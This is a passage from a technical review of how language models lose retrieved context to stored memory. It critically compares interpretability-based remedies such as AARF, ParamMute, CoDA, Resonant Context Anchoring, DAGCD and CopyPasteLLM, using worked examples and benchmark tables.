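Several experiments cover individual steps of the proposed test. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) describes rescaling attention between the question, the retrieved text and the answer at chosen layers while a model responds, without retraining it. This method acts on whole groups of tokens, but the test needs to target the right word. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) shows that a head's attention pattern and its output can have opposite effects. When the researchers took each separately from a copy of the model trained on corrupted data, one head's pattern lowered performance and its output raised it.

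*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines a model's errors in a task where it must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. In a simplified circuit that normally gave the right name, the researchers changed only the signals that control where its copying heads attend. The circuit then chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts the model had got wrong. Changing the representation of the right name that those heads received reproduced the error on only 35. Most of these errors could therefore arise from misdirected attention, even if the copying step works.

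*When Context Changes* (2026) is the closest match to the proposed test. Its prompts give a value and later update it, and Pythia-160M sometimes answers with the old one. The paper reports attention and copying separately for two important heads. The copying figure measures how strongly the new value's vector favours its own token over the best alternative, before attention is applied.

| Head | Attention to new value: right answers | Attention to new value: wrong answers | Copying: right answers | Copying: wrong answers |
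|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 10 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Layer 8, head 2 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In wrong answers, attention to the new value fell sharply while copying barely changed, which is the pattern expected from neglect. Restoring the inputs that determine which tokens match the second head's query closed 75% of the gap in the final answer score, while random replacements closed at most about 17%. But removing the heads that favoured the new value had no more effect than removing random heads, so removal alone would not have revealed their role.

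Pythia-160M is far smaller than the models that Sun and colleagues studied. Both candidate answers were in its input, so the experiment resembles the Seekr errors, where a model used another year's figures, more than a conflict between a document and memory. The method would work in both cases if researchers can identify the heads that carry the document's answer.

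## What each diagnosis implies for reducing hallucination

Each way for the document to lose has its own remedy, shown here for the invented shipping example:

| Failure | What happens to "Oslo" | Matching remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | The heads give it little attention | Shorten or reorder the input, or redirect attention |
| Weak copying | The heads attend to it but pass on little | Strengthen the heads' output |
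| Cancellation | A later component lowers its score | Weaken that component |
| Overwriting by a stronger memory | It keeps its score, but "Bergen" scores higher | Weaken the feed-forward output |

Two of the methods described earlier each match one row of the table. Correcting for position bias redirects attention, and CoRect cancels feed-forward output that lowers the score of the document's answer. Developers can shorten or reorder the input to any model, but the other remedies require access to the model's internal computations.

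A remedy for the wrong failure can replace one error with another. Suppose the input also contains a notice about a different firm, based in Hamburg. The copying head puts half of its attention on "Hamburg" and a tenth on "Oslo", so the scores are 2.5 for "Hamburg", 0.5 for "Oslo" and 3 for the remembered "Bergen". Doubling the head's output raises "Hamburg" to 5 and "Oslo" only to 1, so the model gives the other firm's city. Cutting the feed-forward output to a fifth lowers "Bergen" to 0.6, and the model still answers "Hamburg". Only shifting attention to "Oslo" would help. But that also fails when the memory is strong enough: if "Bergen" scores 6, "Oslo" reaches only 5 even with all of the head's attention.

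### Stronger heads and weaker feed-forward layers

Sun and colleagues blame both lost context and excess memory, and their remedy acts on both. The method, Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF), leaves the model's weights alone and intervenes only at tokens that look risky. It calculates the risk from the two scores they had developed for detection:

$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} \text{PKS}^{\,l}(t) - \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} \text{ECS}^{\,l,h}(t)$$

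Here F is a set of feed-forward layers linked to hallucination, A is a set of copying heads, and α and β are positive constants. If the risk exceeds a threshold τ, AARF multiplies what these components add to the residual stream:

$$\text{head output} \rightarrow m_A \times \text{head output}, \qquad \text{FFN output} \rightarrow m_F \times \text{FFN output}$$

On RAGTruth, Sun and colleagues set $m_A$ to 5 and $m_F$ to 0.2 for all three Llama models, which scaled up the selected heads 25-fold relative to the selected feed-forward layers. They set the threshold to 0.4 for the two Llama-2 models and 0 for Llama-3-8B. On Dolly, they used milder multipliers of 2 and 0.5, with a threshold of 0.6.

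If the whole score of "Bergen" came from the selected layers, the RAGTruth settings would correct all four failures in the first worked example. "Oslo" would outscore "Bergen" by 2.5 to 0.6 under neglect and by 20 to 1.2 under a stronger memory. We therefore can't infer the cause of the original error from an improvement under AARF. Strong multipliers would also make the Hamburg error worse by raising the score of "Hamburg" to 12.5.

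AARF may change far more than a few late layers. Its formulas use the same symbols as the token-level detector for the sets of copying heads and feed-forward layers. On RAGTruth, that detector used three copying heads and nearly all the feed-forward layers in Llama-3-8B. If AARF acts on the same components, it shrinks the output of nearly every feed-forward layer in that model to a fifth of its size at each risky token.

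To evaluate AARF, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more truthful of two answers, one written with the method and one without. They conclude that it reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". In the prompt, they identified which answer came from AARF, listed it first, and described ties as generally not needed. Any of these could have influenced the choice. They also don't report results for the two changes separately, so the benefit could come from the heads, the feed-forward layers or both.

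### Switching off feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, concentrate on the feed-forward half of this approach. They change the calculation in selected layers to

$$\text{FFN}^{\,l}(x) = \left(\lambda \, \sigma(K^l x)\right)^{\top} V^l$$

where $K^l$ contains the layer's stored patterns, σ is its activation function, and $V^l$ contains the vectors it adds when patterns match. Multiplying the matches by λ multiplies the layer's whole output by λ, so this is the same operation as AARF's. But ParamMute sets λ to 0 in eight layers, and it does so for every token.

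To choose the layers, Huang, Liu and colleagues measured the share of each layer's patterns that were active. In Llama-3-8B, this share was higher for unfaithful answers in a band of middle-to-late layers. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern, typically between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. However, they labelled an answer unfaithful if it was the one the model gave most often without the document and it contradicted the document. The comparison is therefore between wrong and right answers from memory, and may not apply to errors the model makes when it has the document.

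Switching off the selected layers made the unfaithful answers less likely, which is causal evidence that these layers support them. The effect on faithful answers is unclear because the appendix describes them as becoming more likely in one passage and slightly less likely in another.

ParamMute also has a training stage, so it is not purely an inference-time method. Huang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the suppressed model on 32,580 questions with documents. One part of the training raises the probability of the right answer, y, given the question q and the document c. The other part applies a penalty unless the document makes that answer much more likely:

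$$\left[\gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\right]_+$$

The plus sign means the penalty is never below zero. The margin γ rises from 1 to 5 during training, and at 5 the right answer must be about 148 times as likely with the document as without it. A model can meet this target by using documents better or by getting worse at answering from memory. After training, ParamMute gave right answers an extremely low probability when it had no document.

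The main test, CoFaithfulQA, fits the definition of RAG hallucination well because the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues asked the model each question five times without the document and kept the questions where it gave the same answer at least three times. From these, they kept only the ones where GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus both judged that this answer conflicted with the document. The table gives average results for Llama-3-8B. The first column of figures shows how often the output contained the document's answer, and the second shows how often it contained the remembered one.

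| Version | Document's answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Suppression only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Suppression and training | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Training, with attention suppressed in the same layers | 68.4% | 6.8% |
| Training, with random feed-forward layers suppressed | 67.7% | 7.2% |

Suppression alone made the model use the document about five percentage points more often, which supports the view that these layers contribute to some errors. Training alone helped slightly more, and combining the two added almost nothing except a small further drop in answers from memory. When followed by training, suppressing attention in the same layers worked nearly as well as suppressing the feed-forward output, so targeting feed-forward layers has little advantage, at least once training has let the model adjust.

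In 11 of the 50 wrong predictions that Huang, Liu and colleagues examined by hand, the model gave its stored answer despite the suppression. They repeated each of these 11 questions five times, and on eight of them the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Another 24 of the 50 were partial matches and 10 were annotation errors, so exact-match scores overstate the number of real contradictions that remain.

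The suppressed layers do more than recall facts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ParamMute scored 9.9%, compared with 64.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Restoring half of the layers' output raised the score to 54.4%, and restoring all of it raised the score to 63.7%. A developer could switch off the suppression when there are no documents. But a question may need both a retrieved figure and a calculation, as many questions about financial statements do, and full suppression could then prevent an error in the figure but cause one in the calculation. Use of the document also fell sharply when the number of suppressed layers reached ten.

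### Reweighting attention by similarity

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, place the failure in attention. In their account, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, heads in the middle-to-late layers don't give enough priority to the relevant context, and this lets stored knowledge dominate. They calculate a context score (ES) and a parametric score (PS) for each token at each layer, then combine them up to layer l:

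$$\text{CR}^{\,l} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{l} \text{PS}^{\,k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(\text{PS}^{\,k} + \text{ES}^{\,k}\right)}$$

To choose which layers to intervene in, CoDA multiplies each layer's average for this ratio by the gap between the ratio's averages for hallucinated and factual tokens, then picks the layers with the highest results. The gap was close to zero in early layers and grew sharply in the middle-to-late ones.

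A low context score doesn't show that attention failed, because the score is essentially ECS calculated by layer and can be low from either neglect or information loss. The combined ratio is also ambiguous because it can rise without any change in the context score. If both scores start at 0.5 and PS doubles, the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.67 even though attention is the same.

The intervention itself has several steps. CoDA averages attention over all heads and query positions, and selects the K context tokens that receive the most. These tokens serve as anchors. Within each head, it then measures how similar every token's value vector is to those of the anchors:

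$$S_j = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k \in T} \cos(v_j, v_k)$$

T is the set of anchors. After rescaling these similarities to lie between 0 and 1, which gives $\tilde{S}_j$, CoDA turns each one into a multiplier and applies it to the attention weight:

$$w_j = \alpha + (2 - 2\alpha)\,\sigma\!\left(\tau(\tilde{S}_j - 0.5)\right), \qquad \tilde{a}_j = a_j w_j$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and τ controls its steepness. If α is 0.5, the multipliers lie between 0.5 and 1.5. They increase the influence of tokens whose values resemble those of the anchors and reduce the influence of dissimilar tokens. Shi and colleagues do not report their values of α, τ or K.

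CoDA's choice of anchors fits poorly with the diagnosis. If attention has gone to the Hamburg notice, "Hamburg" becomes an anchor and CoDA strengthens whatever resembles it. It should work best when attention already favours the right passage, but not strongly enough. The printed formula also favours early tokens, because a token can receive attention only from itself and later positions. With attention spread evenly over a 500-token input, the first token would score about ten times as high as the 250th.

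In Shi and colleagues' results, CoDA had the highest use of the document on four of the six CoFaithfulQA datasets, although they describe it as the best method on all six. On HotpotQA questions, it scored 73.1%, against 71.1% for ParamMute and 60.3% for the unmodified model. But the methods may have been tested on different questions. The scores for ParamMute and the unmodified model are identical to those that Huang, Liu and colleagues published for questions where the model's memory contradicts the document. The sample sizes that Shi and colleagues list, such as 1,546 questions for HotpotQA, match the sets where memory *agrees* with the document. If the list is right, CoDA answered easier questions than the methods it beat. The list could also be a mistake, since 73% would be a low score on questions that the model can mostly answer without the document.

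Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare CoDA's answers with those of "ReDeEP", presumably meaning AARF, since ReDeEP itself only detects errors. On RAGTruth, GPT-4o preferred CoDA's answers in 61.1% of cases with Llama-2-7B, 56.1% with Llama-2-13B and 57.5% with Llama-3-8B. These preferences may not mean that CoDA hallucinated less. In an appendix, they discuss five cases judged by human evaluators. The two answers contained the same facts in three of these cases, and in one of those three the evaluator preferred CoDA's answer because it ended by restating the year. The other method clearly hallucinated in only one of the five cases, where it invented proportions for several causes of heart disease.

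CoDA increased response time by about 15% to 17% on the two hallucination benchmarks. In a separate test, the increase ranged from about 13% for 2,600-token prompts to 28% for 341-token prompts.

### Enlarging what the heads copy

Zhao, Gao and colleagues, in *Resonant Context Anchoring* (Findings of ACL 2026), start from the opposite diagnosis. They propose that attention heads attend to the right tokens, but that the value vectors the heads collect are too small compared with what the feed-forward layers add. They call this a "gain deficit" rather than a routing error. In the shipping example, it would be weak copying, a stronger memory or both. They do not compare the sizes of these vectors in right and wrong answers, so the diagnosis remains a hypothesis that the method's results are meant to support.

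The method leaves the attention weights as they are and enlarges the value vectors of context tokens. The multiplier depends on the token's raw attention score $s_j$, before softmax:

$$w_j = 1 + \gamma \ln\left(1 + e^{s_j}\right), \qquad \text{head output} = \sum_j a_j \left(w_j v_j\right)$$

The logarithm is close to 0 when the raw score $s_j$ is very negative and close to $s_j$ when $s_j$ is large. With γ at 0.04, a token with a raw score of 7.6 gets a multiplier of 1.30, and one with a raw score of 0 gets 1.03.

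These multipliers are so small that they change the answer only when the competing scores are close. If "Oslo" has a raw score of 7.6 and receives 80% of the attention, as in the healthy case, its contribution rises from 4 points to 5.2, which is still below the 6 points for a strongly remembered "Bergen". In a long input where "Oslo" receives only 10% of the attention, its contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

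A less obvious weakness is that the multiplier depends on the absolute size of the raw scores, which doesn't affect attention. If every raw score in a head falls by 10, softmax gives the same attention weights, but the multiplier for "Oslo" drops from 1.30 to less than 1.01. Two heads with identical attention can therefore be amplified by very different amounts.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, comparing it only with the unmodified models. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly on NQ-Swap, whose passages contain substituted names.

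| γ | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 60.6 | 76.1 |
| 0.02 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| 0.04 | 64.5 | 77.2 |
| 0.05 | 64.1 | 77.5 |
| 0.08 | 62.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.10 | 58.4 | 73.5 |
| 0.12 | 52.1 | 68.2 |

The best gains are 3.9 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the main results use the best value of γ from this same table. Other gains varied widely. On MemoTrap, where a model must complete a well-known proverb with an unfamiliar ending, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 77.4% in the 70B model but only from 64.4% to 65.8% in the 8B model. A score for the factual consistency of news summaries rose from 47.6 to 50.1 in the 8B model and by less than half a point in the 70B model.

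Too much amplification damages the generated text. Above γ = 0.1, perplexity rose sharply, and accuracy fell below that of the unmodified model. At the recommended settings, amplification did almost no harm on questions without useful context. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56.58% to 56.52%.

### Opposite diagnoses, the same sum

CoDA changes attention weights, and Resonant Context Anchoring changes value vectors. A head multiplies the two together, so as printed, both methods calculate the same kind of sum:

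$$\sum_j (a_j w_j)\, v_j \;=\; \sum_j a_j\, (w_j v_j) \;=\; \sum_j a_j w_j v_j$$

The equality holds because CoDA applies its multiplier after softmax, when the attention weights already add up to 1. Shi and colleagues describe no step that rescales the changed weights to add up to 1 again. They describe the method as amplifying "evidence-aligned value states", which could equally describe Resonant Context Anchoring. The methods differ in how they choose $w_j$ and in which layers they use it, but a head's output is the same whether the multiplier is applied to the attention weight or to the value.

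Rescaling would make a real difference:

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_k a_k w_k}$$

Suppose "Oslo" has 80% of the attention and a multiplier of 1.3, and all other tokens have a multiplier of 1. Without rescaling, "Oslo" contributes 0.8 × 1.3 × 5 = 5.2 points. With rescaling, its share of the attention becomes 1.04 / 1.24, or 84%, and it contributes 4.2 points. Redistributing attention alone could produce at most 5 points, which would require "Oslo" to have all of the head's attention. So CoDA, as printed, can increase the strength of a head's output as well as change where it comes from.

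Resonant Context Anchoring uses larger multipliers for tokens that already have high raw scores, so it changes each token's share of the output as well as the output's overall strength. If "Oslo" starts with 80% of the weighted total and gets a multiplier of 1.30 while all other tokens get 1.03, its share rises to about 83%. Zhao and colleagues are right that the attention weights don't change, but the multipliers still change the tokens' relative influence.

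If either method works, we therefore still can't tell whether attention was misdirected or the signal was weak. AARF's treatment of copying heads uses the same sum with $w_j = 5$ for every token. This changes only the strength of the heads' output, but AARF also weakens the feed-forward layers, so its results don't isolate the effect of that change either.

Two variants could separate the explanations. The first would use the multipliers but rescale the weights, which redistributes attention without increasing the total. The second would give every token the same multiplier, which strengthens the output without redistributing attention. An error that only the first variant corrected would point to attention, while one that only the second corrected would point to weak copying or a stronger memory. The multipliers would have to stay moderate, because a large enough increase in strength can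 also compensate for too little attention to the context. Neither paper reports this comparison.

### Raising context words in the output

A method can also change the final probabilities without altering the layers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues developed one such method, DAGCD, after examining wrong answers by Llama-2-7B (*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, 2025). In 43% of the errors, the first token of the right answer ranked second to fourth in the model's prediction, and in 66% it ranked in the top ten. They conclude that the model identifies the relevant context but gives it too little priority.

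This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a plausible answer can rank in the top ten without the document. A model asked for a Norwegian firm's head office might rank "Oslo" highly from general knowledge. Huang, Zhang and colleagues do not report how the right tokens rank when the document is removed. In the other third of the errors, the right token was outside the top ten, and many of these may be cases of neglect.

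DAGCD trains a small classifier to recognise, from attention alone, which context tokens the model is using. The classifier needs as few as 100 labelled tokens, taken from questions that the model got wrong without the document and right with it. In such cases, it identified the tokens of the right answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. This shows where attention goes when a model uses a document successfully, but not when it fails to.

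As the model writes, DAGCD uses ten attention heads to build a probability distribution U over the context tokens that the classifier selects. It keeps only those that are also among the model's ten most likely next tokens, and adds them to the original probabilities P:

$$P' = P + \alpha \, H(P) \, U$$

H(P) is the entropy of the prediction, scaled between 0 and 1, so the document gets more weight when the prediction is less certain. The constant α is 2 for base models and 4 for chat models.

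In wrong answers, the average entropy was 0.36 and the average top probability was 0.25. Suppose "Bergen" has a probability of 0.25 and "Oslo" has 0.11, and U gives "Oslo" 0.5. In a base model, DAGCD then raises the probability of "Oslo" by 2 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.36, to 0.47, making it the top candidate. The new values no longer add up to 1, but this doesn't matter when the model picks the highest. If attention has gone to "Hamburg" instead, "Hamburg" gets the same boost, provided it is among the top ten candidates. A confident memory is also difficult to overcome. If "Bergen" has 0.95 and "Oslo" has 0.05, the scaled entropy is only about 0.02 in Llama-2, so DAGCD can add at most about 0.04 to "Oslo".

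The table gives the average percentage of exact matches on seven question-answering datasets.

| Model | Unmodified | DAGCD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 59.9 | 61.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.6 | 59.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | 59.0 |

DAGCD improved base models by 5 to 13 points but chat models by only about 1 to 2. Huang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to chat models' lower uncertainty, which limits how much DAGCD changes their output. Most RAG systems use chat models, so the smaller figures are more relevant. On TriviaQA, DAGCD made Llama-2-7B-Chat 2.5 points less accurate. DAGCD needs only one pass through the model per token, compared with two for context-aware decoding. Huang, Zhang and colleagues warn that in very long or noisy inputs, the classifier could select and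 amplify irrelevant tokens.

### Training a model to copy

Instead of correcting each word as the model writes it, developers can train the model to stay close to the document's wording. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, took this approach after comparing the question-answering responses of six models in RAGTruth. Models that copied more from the passages tended to have fewer hallucinations. They measured copying in two ways:

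$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f|, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

|A| is the length of the answer in tokens, and |f| is the length of each copied fragment. If a ten-token answer contains copied fragments of five and three tokens, κ is 0.8 and δ is 3.4. The second measure gives more credit for long quotations. With only six models, the link between copying and accuracy could reflect other differences between them.

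Long and colleagues produced training examples with three prompting methods. One selects relevant sentences from the document and puts them in order. Another lets the model add short transitions between the copied sentences. In the third, one model writes an answer and another reviews it for copying, relevance and fluency until the answer meets a threshold. They then trained models to prefer these answers to ordinary ones using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If the right answer was available, they added it to the best copied response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses.

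The resulting model, CopyPasteLLM, was trained on only 365 samples. On FaithEval, whose test documents contain false statements that the model should follow, the Llama-3-8B version scored 92.8%. The strongest competing method scored 80.2% after training on 18,000 samples. With Mistral-7B, the scores were 89.3% and 77.1%. Some of the training samples came from FaithEval, and although Long and colleagues removed them from the test, the remaining questions have the same format. The samples also taught the model to end with a definite answer, so some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from copying.

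Long and colleagues then examined how training had changed the model internally. They ran it with and without the document and collected the most likely tokens at each step of its reasoning, along with the hidden states. They took tokens found in the document to represent contextual knowledge, and tokens the model preferred without the document to represent stored knowledge. The trained model represented contextual knowledge similarly to the original model, but its confidence in its stored knowledge had changed. They conclude that training altered how much the model relies on memory rather than how it represents the document.

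This result fits the stronger-memory explanation better than neglect. If training had mainly taught the heads to find passages they used to miss, the representation of the document's content would probably have changed more. The evidence is indirect, however, because a token can be both in the document and in the model's memory, and two hidden states can be similar overall but differ in the small component that decides the answer. The tests also used false documents, which conflict with the model's memory by design. Training might change other things in a model whose mistakes come mostly from long inputs or similar passages.

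Copying can make answers harder to read. When Mistral-7B answered RAGTruth questions by reordering sentences from the documents, its text had a perplexity of 65.6, compared with 19.5 for an ordinary prompt that asked it to use the documents. Adding transitions did not help (73.3), but the version with a reviewer had a perplexity of 18.5. With Llama-3.1-8B, strict reordering caused almost no loss of fluency, so the effect depends on the model.

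### Obeying the wrong document

Many of these results come from tests that reward a model for repeating false information from a document, including the question-answering benchmarks NQ-Swap, FaithEval and ConFiQA. Using false information is a convenient way to create a conflict with the model's memory, but a model that behaved this way in actual use would spread a document's errors.

Testing on counterfactual documents can exaggerate how much a method reduces RAG hallucination when the documents are accurate. ParamMute raised Llama-3-8B's use of the document by 47 percentage points on ConFiQA, from 22.5% to 69.8%. On CoFaithfulQA, where the documents are accurate, the gain was 6 points. Part of the difference is that the unmodified model scored very low on ConFiQA, so it had much more room to improve.

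Whether greater obedience is worthwhile depends on how often the document is right when it disagrees with the model. Let d be that share, and suppose the model's memory is right in all the other conflicts. If a method makes the model follow the document in an additional share Δ of conflicts, accuracy in those conflicts changes by

$$\Delta d - \Delta(1 - d) = \Delta(2d - 1)$$

For a well-maintained archive in which the document is right in 95% of conflicts, a model that follows the document 10 percentage points more often gains 9 points of accuracy on those conflicts. For search results right in only 40% of conflicts, the same change lowers accuracy by 2 points. The break-even point is 50%, but it would be lower if the document and the model's memory were sometimes both wrong, because switching between two wrong answers doesn't change accuracy.

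None of the methods described here checks whether a document is reliable. AARF and DAGCD intervene more when their scores suggest risk or uncertainty, but those scores come from the model's internal state, which may be similar whether the document corrects an outdated memory or contradicts an accurate one. Developers who use these methods therefore have to make sure separately that the documents are reliable.
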